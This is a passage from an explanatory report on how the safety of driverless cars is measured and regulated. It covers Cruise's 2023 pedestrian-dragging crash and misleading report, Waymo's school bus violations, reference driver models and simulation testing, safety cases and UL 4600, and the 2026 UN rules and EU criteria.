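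In some ways this was a better comparison than Tesla's, because the human drivers did the same job in the same city and instruments in their cars recorded minor crashes that police records miss. But a million miles is too short a distance to show much about rare, severe crashes. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

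Waymo was operating in the same city at the same time, also with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but its good record since then would not have predicted Cruise's future. A crash rate applies only to a particular combination of software, sensors, streets, speeds, hours and remote staff, and the companies differ on all of these. Tesla, for instance, relies on cameras without lidar. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered that we don't know. That was too pessimistic about Waymo's injury crashes, but it is still true of most other fleets.

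Even within one company, the crash rate of cars with a supervising driver doesn't show how safe the cars would be without one. Suppose a system makes a mistake every 50,000 miles that would cause a crash if the driver didn't step in, and the driver catches 99 of every 100. The car then crashes once every 5 million miles. Without the driver, the same software would crash 100 times as often.

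## Failures that average crash rates do not capture

In October 2023 Cruise claimed far fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and by its own account none of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Then one of its cars hit and injured a pedestrian, and within a month California took the whole driverless fleet off the road. The regulator based its decision mainly on what the car did after hitting the pedestrian and what Cruise told the authorities about it, rather than on the crash rate.

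### The Cruise crash

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the night of October 2, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a red light in central San Francisco. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

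| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| +1.78 | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
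| +1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger an immediate stop | |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, and that the Cruise car might have done so even if it had reacted to the first collision. The second conclusion seems generous to Cruise. The car travelled about 24 metres between the two impacts, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 5 metres. It could have stopped before reaching her by braking hard at any time in the two seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so many drivers would have braked too late. But the car had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with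 a collision between them. It sped up slightly because it did not predict that either would enter its lane.

That excuse does not apply to the dragging. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane but did not register this because of a map error. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

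Crash statistics reflect almost none of this. The collision counts as one crash with a serious injury, and it would have counted as one crash if the car had stopped and not moved again. Police held the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 0.01 to 0.1 times per million miles. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet could therefore have this fault in every car and still hurt fewer people than human drivers do.

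### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company meant to show the dragging by playing the full video, so nobody mentioned it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that afternoon also left out the dragging, and the company did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash.

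Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Cruise has since admitted more than the firm found, accepting responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to impede or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

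The false report is also a problem for crash rates, which depend on what companies report. If a company leaves out the worst part of a crash, outsiders usually have no way to notice.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles halved Cruise's San Francisco fleet in August 2023 after a car hit a fire truck, as the trade association NACS noted in *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars everywhere, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and resources it would need.

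### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped while children get on and off. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to students getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and its investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely done this before.

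Waymo's cars are programmed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a single software release, dated August 20, had changed how the cars predict what other road users are about to do. As a result, a car waiting behind a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. All 3,067 driverless vehicles had the fault. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

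Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted more. Its letter to Waymo listed 19 violations by November 20, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place, though the company kept installing the fix for another twelve days. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo declined, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

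The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026 (Education Week (2026)) and later added another case from March 25 (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*).

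One of the January cases had a different cause from the autumn ones. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo on a four-lane street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix could not have prevented this, because the mistake was the assistant's. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

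On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation into Waymo's school bus incidents and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix worked. Most of the incidents the agency has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

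The rate of violations may well have fallen since the fix, even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was on the road for about two months, while the period since the fix is close to a year, and Waymo drives more miles now. In Austin the rate seems to have fallen, from 19 violations in the first three months of the school year to about five in the next eight weeks, which included the holidays. But the number did not fall close to zero, as it should have after a successful repair. Both the recall query and the NTSB investigation were still open in November 2026.

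None of this shows up in Waymo's crash rate, because no car hit anyone. Waymo may be right that its cars pass fewer school buses than human drivers do, but its recall filing gives no figures for its cars or for human drivers.

### Other incidents since 2025

On the morning that the NTSB opened its school bus investigation, a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school, during drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. A car that brakes as soon as a child appears can still be at fault if it was driving too fast past double-parked cars outside a school.

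The NTSB is also reviewing cases in Austin in which driverless cars passed lowered railway crossing arms and drove the wrong way on the University of Texas campus, according to Talk1370. These mistakes are rare, but a sober adult hardly ever makes them. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* also describes cars parking in bike lanes and blocking emergency vehicles. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by two minutes may contribute to a death without touching anybody, and no crash database would link the death to the delay.

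On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymos stopped at junctions until the company suspended its service. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes check with remote staff first, and that so many cars sent requests at the same time that the staff fell behind. Human drivers also coped badly with the dark signals, but they didn't rely on a shared group of remote staff.

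### When every car has the same fault

Waymo's August software spread the same school bus error to a whole fleet within a few weeks. Cruise's 2024 recall for unexpected hard braking covered 1,194 vehicles, and the company estimated that 100% of them had the defect (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2024).

Shared faults also undermine the statistics. The intervals around a crash rate assume that crashes happen independently and that the past is representative of the future. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten people every year. A driverless fleet replaces them and kills nobody for nine years, and then a bad update kills 50 people in an afternoon. The fleet has halved deaths over the decade, from 100 to 50, but its record from the first nine years could not have revealed the risk.

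Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo decided on its school bus fix on October 30 and had it in every car 18 days later, and nobody can retrain three thousand human drivers in that time. Whether this speed makes up for the danger of a fault in every car depends on how quickly a company notices the fault and how often the repair works. Waymo's first known school bus case was on September 22, eight weeks before the fix reached every car, and the fix was incomplete.

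### Who bears the risk

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 20 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 35%, but deaths among pedestrians, who get no benefit from the ride, would rise by 50%.

Cruise's cars had a fault that could make them brake hard for something harmless, which protected their own passengers from a mistake but endangered whoever was close behind. Cruise described the risk this way in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*. A motorcyclist close behind would be hurt more than someone in an SUV.

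Waymo's record shows no such shift among the groups it reports, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists have fallen by more than its total. But those categories don't separate children from adults, and the school bus violations put children at risk where the law specially protects them. Children near schools are probably safer around Waymos than around human drivers if the pedestrian figures hold for them, but nobody has published enough data to confirm this.

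### Does a better average excuse negligent driving?

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who has criticised Tesla's figures, argues that a good average record does not excuse individual failures. If a person runs a red light and kills someone, the court asks whether a reasonable driver would have done the same, even if the driver has a clean thirty-year record or the average driver is worse. Koopman wants the computer driver to owe other people the same duty of care, with the manufacturer responsible when it fails. Under that standard, the crashes a company's cars avoid would not excuse one of them driving past a stopped school bus. He also counts it as a separate failure if a car shifts risk onto vulnerable people, even when total risk falls.

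The reply is that a death or injury is just as bad whatever kind of mistake caused it. Using Waymo's figures, its cars have about 7 injury crashes per 10 million miles. If regulators grounded the fleet and people drove the same distance, they would have about 38, or about half that if nobody replaced the miles Waymo's cars drive without passengers. On this view, a regulator who bans the cars because of one shocking failure is choosing more injuries of a familiar kind that don't make the news.

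That arithmetic is strong, but it requires a large and well-measured safety advantage, which Waymo has and Cruise never showed. Cruise also left part of its worst crash out of its report, so even someone who cares only about total harm should have wanted it suspended. By the same measure, a city might do better to put people on public transport than in robotaxis. Streetsblog USA cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders.

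For most faults, the two positions recommend the same thing. Fixing the school bus software reduces total harm, and so does making the company liable if it is slow to fix it, because liability gives the company a reason to look for faults before they hurt anyone. A good average is a reason to let the fleet keep driving in other situations while the company fixes the fault, but not a reason to leave the fault unfixed.

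When a fault can't be fixed quickly, counting total harm and holding self-driving cars to the rules for human drivers can lead to different decisions. Austin's demand would have kept Waymos off the road for about eight hours of every school day. If the cars prevent more injuries in those hours than the bus violations threaten to cause, someone counting total harm would let them run. Koopman's argument supports taking them off the road, since no human driver may keep passing stopped school buses while trying to improve. A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off streets where buses are stopping, seems better here because it would give up much less of the benefit. Waymo would have a stronger case for refusing this restriction if it published how often its cars and human drivers illegally pass the same buses.

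## How developers argue a vehicle is safe before it is launched

Waymo now has a record of 271 million driverless miles, but like every developer, it had none when it first sent out a car with nobody at the wheel. Testing with a human in the driver's seat helps, but it produces too few serious crashes to compare with the human rate. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads without a collision likely to injure anyone seriously, but human drivers in Phoenix would be expected to have fewer than one such crash over that distance.

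Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, counted 47 collisions over those miles, 29 of them only in simulation. When a test driver took over, engineers simulated the moment without the takeover to see whether there would have been a collision. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, say that neither simulation nor road driving alone can show that a car is ready.

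Before launch, a developer has to predict how the car will behave, usually by comparing its software with a model of a human driver. The developer also has to persuade others that the prediction is sound, usually with a written argument called a safety case.

### The model driver in Waymo's tests

Waymo's reference driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it begins. Real drivers sometimes look away, at a mirror or a phone, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

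The hardest part to model is how quickly such a driver responds. Engineers have traditionally used a fixed reaction time, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why this fails. First, people respond faster when a situation is more urgent. In experiments where the car in front braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the experimental setup, mainly the gap between the cars, explained 88% of the variation. Second, it is often unclear when to start measuring the response time. A car approaching on a side road may be visible for several seconds before it is obvious that it won't give way.

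NIEON's clock starts when events first contradict what the driver expected. Analysts watch recordings of real crashes and near-crashes and mark that moment, then mark the moment when the surprising event has fully unfolded. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. The analysts then fit a straight line to the responses of drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

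Suppose a is 0.4 seconds and b is 0.7, both invented values. If a car runs a red light and the surprise takes half a second to unfold, the model driver responds after 0.75 seconds. If a car creeps out of a side road over two seconds, the model driver responds after 1.8 seconds.

Waymo makes the test stricter or easier by changing the parameter *a*, which is roughly like picking a quicker or slower part of the human population. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo uses a lower *a* for emergencies involving pedestrians and cyclists than for those involving vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are more easily hurt, but it doesn't give the values.

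Once the model driver responds, it brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, reaching that rate in just over a quarter of a second. The simulator also runs braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes. This favours the model, since a real driver has to pick one without knowing how the others would turn out.

Like other reference driver models, NIEON leaves out everything before the emergency. The model driver starts at whatever speed Waymo's software was driving, even if that was too fast.

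### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Part of Waymo's evidence about deaths comes from simulated replays of fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where the company already carried passengers. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with the city's 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records. The firm's experts didn't know that Waymo would use their work.

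The researchers left out vehicles the software couldn't stand in for, such as heavy trucks, and roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and adjusted the timing so the car met the other road user as the original driver had. The "initiator" is whoever first did something surprising, such as running a red light, and the "responder" is whoever had to react.

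| Waymo's role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The 100% success rate is limited evidence of safety. Waymo (2021) attributes it to consistent driving that follows the rules, such as yielding, leaving proper gaps and obeying signals. This half of the study therefore mostly tests whether the software repeats human mistakes, such as running red lights, and not whether it makes new ones. Even taken at face value, 52 successes in 52 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

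The responder result is more informative because the software had to handle someone else's dangerous driving. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which is also the most common kind of injury crash for Waymos on the road.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared Waymo's software with NIEON in the 16 responder cases in which the car needed to brake or swerve urgently. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%.

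Two crashes out of 16 is a small difference, and careful driving before an emergency develops matters more. Apart from the three rear-end cases and these 16, the software avoided the other 20 of the 39 crashes through ordinary careful driving, without any emergency manoeuvre. NIEON drives just as carefully, so an attentive human who drove as cautiously as Waymo would have avoided 30 of the 39 crashes, against Waymo's 32. Most of the benefit in these simulations seems to come from caution and attention, and only a little from faster reactions.

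The 2021 study's researchers acknowledge other limits. Each simulation gives a single outcome and doesn't account for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software's performance. Police also reported that many of the original drivers were impaired, which makes them easier to outperform. The study is good evidence that the software could handle a range of deadly situations, but it doesn't predict a death rate.

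### The simpler model in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators use reference driver models too. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the human may look away. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and the UN later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation forbids these systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it uses simulations of "a skilled and attentive human driver" to determine which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, when the car ahead pulls out and reveals something slower, or when the car ahead brakes.

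Unlike NIEON, this model driver always takes the same time to respond. When another car cuts in, the response time starts once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It then brakes without swerving, and the braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 metres per second squared).

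Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h. The gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, until the automated car brakes. With the model driver in control, the gap shrinks like this:

| Stage | Time | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
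| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap was more than 10 metres when the clock started, the model driver avoids the collision, and the automated car must too. If the gap was smaller, the collision counts as unpreventable. A system that brakes as hard as the model driver but starts after 1.5 seconds would need about 12 metres, so it would fail the test at 11 metres. A system that starts after 0.3 seconds needs only about 5 metres. If a software fault caused it to hit the other car from a gap of 7 metres, the collision would still count as unpreventable, even though the system could have stopped in time.

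The result also depends on how the test's designers describe the cut-in. They might specify the gap at the moment the other car's side reaches the lane line. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has by then drifted 0.85 metres from the middle. If it drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, the model driver has had about half a second's warning and needs a gap of 7.3 metres to avoid a collision. If it drifts at half that speed, the driver has had nearly a second and needs only 4.7 metres. If the car crosses the line 6 metres ahead, a collision is therefore unpreventable in the first case and preventable in the second. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the size of this effect varies with the type of situation, the driver model and the test criteria.

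The choice of driver model also matters. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that NIEON and the UN model increase their braking in a similar way, but NIEON does so faster and brakes harder. With the same response time, NIEON would stop about 3 metres sooner from 50 km/h. The regulation has since added a second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently early on to avoid braking hard later, according to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023). This is closer to how a good driver behaves, and it partly fills the gap that NIEON leaves.

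### How far to trust the simulations

Before Waymo started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested the software in more than 13,000 simulated emergencies. Nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues describe several checks on whether the simulator matches reality. Waymo repeated about 70 of the scenarios on a test track using the same software, with soft mannequins in place of people. To pass, the simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. The simulator also used slow computing times, so the simulated car reacted a little late.

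These checks are sensible, but they are easiest to do where a mistake is harmless. Developers cannot crash two cars at high speed on a track for each software release, so they check the most dangerous scenarios against reality the least.

The simulator also needs road users who behave like real people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared computer-generated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, drivers usually brake harder as the collision approaches. In two existing generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other cars mostly kept accelerating toward the collision, while the paper's generator, CrashSim, reproduced the braking. A car that passes tests against unrealistic drivers may have learned to avoid crashes unlike those that happen on real roads. Waymo reduces this problem by building most of its scenarios from recorded sensor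 data, although it increasingly uses synthetic ones.

A bigger concern is whether the scenarios cover what will happen on the road. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from moments when test drivers had taken over and another road user had caused the problem. Of these, 106 (25%) were of kinds that its engineers hadn't anticipated and its scenario library didn't cover. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, which is the purpose of the review.

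The programme also leaves out sensor failures, emergencies that the car itself creates, and any second collision after the car brakes or swerves. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so nobody can convert the results into crashes per million miles. Waymo covers some of these gaps with other tests.

Interpreting the results takes judgement too. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software release had more simulated collisions than the old one. Waymo's engineers found that the new release braked earlier and harder, whereas the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious, noted that it still met the standard set by NIEON, and did no further testing. That was probably the right decision, but it shows that a company can explain away a worse score and that outsiders have to trust its explanation.

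### How a safety case is built

Simulation results need a safety case, an argument that connects them to the claim that the car is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries have long used safety cases, often adopting them after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and it is unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in the circumstances. This definition sets no numerical limit, so the developer has to propose acceptance criteria, which are tests for whether the remaining risk is low enough.

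*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo divides the claim that its vehicles are safe by source of hazard. Some hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Others come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. The rest come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into a car. For each safety criterion, Waymo has to argue that the criterion is reasonable and that the evidence shows the car meets it. The fragment below uses Waymo's published material on its collision tests.

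| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The driverless service poses no unreasonable risk in San Francisco and central Phoenix |
| Sub-claim | The way the car drives poses no unreasonable risk |
| Narrower sub-claim | When someone else causes an emergency, the car responds at least as well as a sober, attentive driver |
| Acceptance criterion | In each of 35 groups of scenarios, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, the car has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON |
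| Why the criterion is reasonable | People expect drivers to be sober and attentive, and NIEON removed 84% of the serious-injury risk in the Chandler emergencies |
| Evidence that the car meets it | Results from more than 13,000 simulations, with about 70 checked on a track |
| Limitations | Leaves out sensor failures and emergencies that the car causes |
| Rejected alternative | Testing every combination of conditions, which could take hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios |

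Grouping the scenarios stops a good overall score from hiding a weakness. Suppose NIEON crashes in 60 scenarios where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and in 20 where a scooter swerves out of a crosswalk. The car crashes in 48 of the pedestrian scenarios and 23 of the scooter scenarios. Its total of 71 crashes is lower than NIEON's 80, but it fails because it does worse with scooters.

The limitations row shows what other parts of the safety case have to cover. Waymo's framework sorts its driving tests by severity, by whether the car caused the conflict, and by whether the car was working normally. It also sorts them by whether they test obeying the law, staying out of conflicts or escaping them, and by whether they judge single events or averages. If no test covers one of these areas, the safety case has a gap.

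### UL 4600 and Waymo's release process

The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, which Philip Koopman helped to develop and which comes from the US standards organisation UL. It covers products that operate without human supervision, and the third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Older car standards deal with component faults and with functions that fall short of their purpose, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes them as insufficient for self-driving cars.

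UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address but doesn't prescribe how to build the argument. Koopman says this flexibility avoids constraining a fast-changing technology. It also means following the standard doesn't prove a car is safe. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

Waymo decides on each release by comparing the software with targets that it sets in advance. According to a slide presentation by Trent Victor of Waymo, people from across the company review the results of each method and advise Waymo's Safety Board, which gives final approval. Missing a target delays the release, according to Favarò and colleagues, and the reviewers also consider whether staff can monitor the fleet and respond to problems.

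Waymo published its release criteria in June 2025. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that the company applies them to new areas, new vehicles and major software upgrades. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) repeats Waymo's statement that no other self-driving company had shared as much detail about the process. This detail is useful, but it mainly covers the method. The 2023 framework doesn't include the safety case itself, so readers can see what kind of evidence Waymo uses but can't check whether it is good enough.

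Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed employees and checked whether staff followed the policies consistently. They concluded that the programme followed an industry best-practice guide and met an international standard for safety cases. Waymo doesn't say in the announcement that the auditors tested the car's driving or judged whether the company's targets were strict enough. The audit is therefore evidence that Waymo follows a sound procedure, but only indirect evidence that the car is safe.

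### Who judges the case

The most serious objection to safety cases is that companies write them for cars they want to launch. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that safety cases tend towards confirmation bias, because the people who write them look for evidence that the system is safe and may leave out other evidence. The 2022 edition of UL's standard points to the same problem by replacing "self-audit" with "self-assessment".

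Waymo takes the objection seriously. Its template requires a statement of limitations and a rejected alternative for each argument, as in the fragment above. The people who write the case did not develop the testing methods, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. In 2021 the company also proposed that regulation begin with developers certifying their own safety cases. Favarò and colleagues admit that the quality of an argument doesn't show whether the car is good or bad.

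A company that predicts a low crash rate will eventually learn from driving on public roads whether it was right, and for common harms it can learn this fairly quickly. Suppose it predicts 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles and the true rate is 0.9. After 10 million miles, the company would expect three crashes but would have had about nine. There is a roughly 80% chance that the count will be seven or more, which is high enough to reject the prediction. If the company expands slowly, it can discover the mistake after about six extra crashes, long before it has driven enough miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes.

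This reply is strong for Waymo, whose injury record over 271 million miles supports the prediction that its cars would be safer than human drivers. It is much weaker for companies that don't publish their mileage. It also leaves the first passengers and the people around them to bear the risk while evidence is collected. An independent assessor who saw the full case before launch and could choose some of the test scenarios would reduce that risk. Some laws now require developers to submit a safety case to a regulator, which makes such a review possible.

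Road data can also test a safety claim only against recorded outcomes. Waymo's release process failed to catch software that made its cars pass stopped school buses, and the crash rate did not reveal the problem afterwards.

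## Where regulators set the bar for driverless vehicles

In June 2026 governments agreed on the first worldwide rules for vehicles that do all the driving. An authority must now review a company's safety case, which companies used to write mainly for themselves. The rules specify the kind of human driver a vehicle must match, but set no required crash rate. Most national laws do the same, so how safe a car has to be depends heavily on who checks it and how.

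### The UN rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two regulations on automated driving systems on June 24, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply it approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that decides it can't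 adopt one has to tell the forum why in writing.

The United Nations (2026) notified its members of Regulation No. 185, on driverless vehicles, on July 30. It takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. No authority can approve a car under it before then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported too early a date, saying the regulation would probably take effect in about a month.

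The main safety requirement, quoted in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), is that "as a general concept" a system's safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, the draft of the global regulation said that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The system also had to respond to whatever was relevant to its driving and try to reduce the severity of any crash it couldn't avoid. The draft set no quantitative performance requirements.

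Nobody can guarantee that a car will never cause a collision. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks international vehicle rules, summarises an SAE proposal for guidance that makes the standard more workable. If a car collides with something during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval how it dealt with the problem. Collisions after launch would go through the monitoring process instead.

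The rules cover the manufacturer as much as the car. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the product's life, and auditors check that system. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, submit a safety case, and report safety problems after launch. Each car must carry a recorder for safety data. A leader of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely on these duties more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

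The drafting group lists remote assistance among the topics that the first version of the rules doesn't address, although a Waymo passed a school bus in January 2026 because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The group expects at least two rounds of amendments. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

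### The EU's number

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for cars that park themselves. It defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than in a manually driven vehicle doing a comparable job. When a manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria, it must also consider any data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the technology, so the comparison is not only with ordinary traffic.

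A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the 2025 US rate of 1.10. Because the figure is per hour, it would allow a slow vehicle more deaths per mile than a fast one. A taxi averaging 10 mph would be allowed 1.0 death per 100 million miles, and a car averaging 60 mph would be allowed 0.17.

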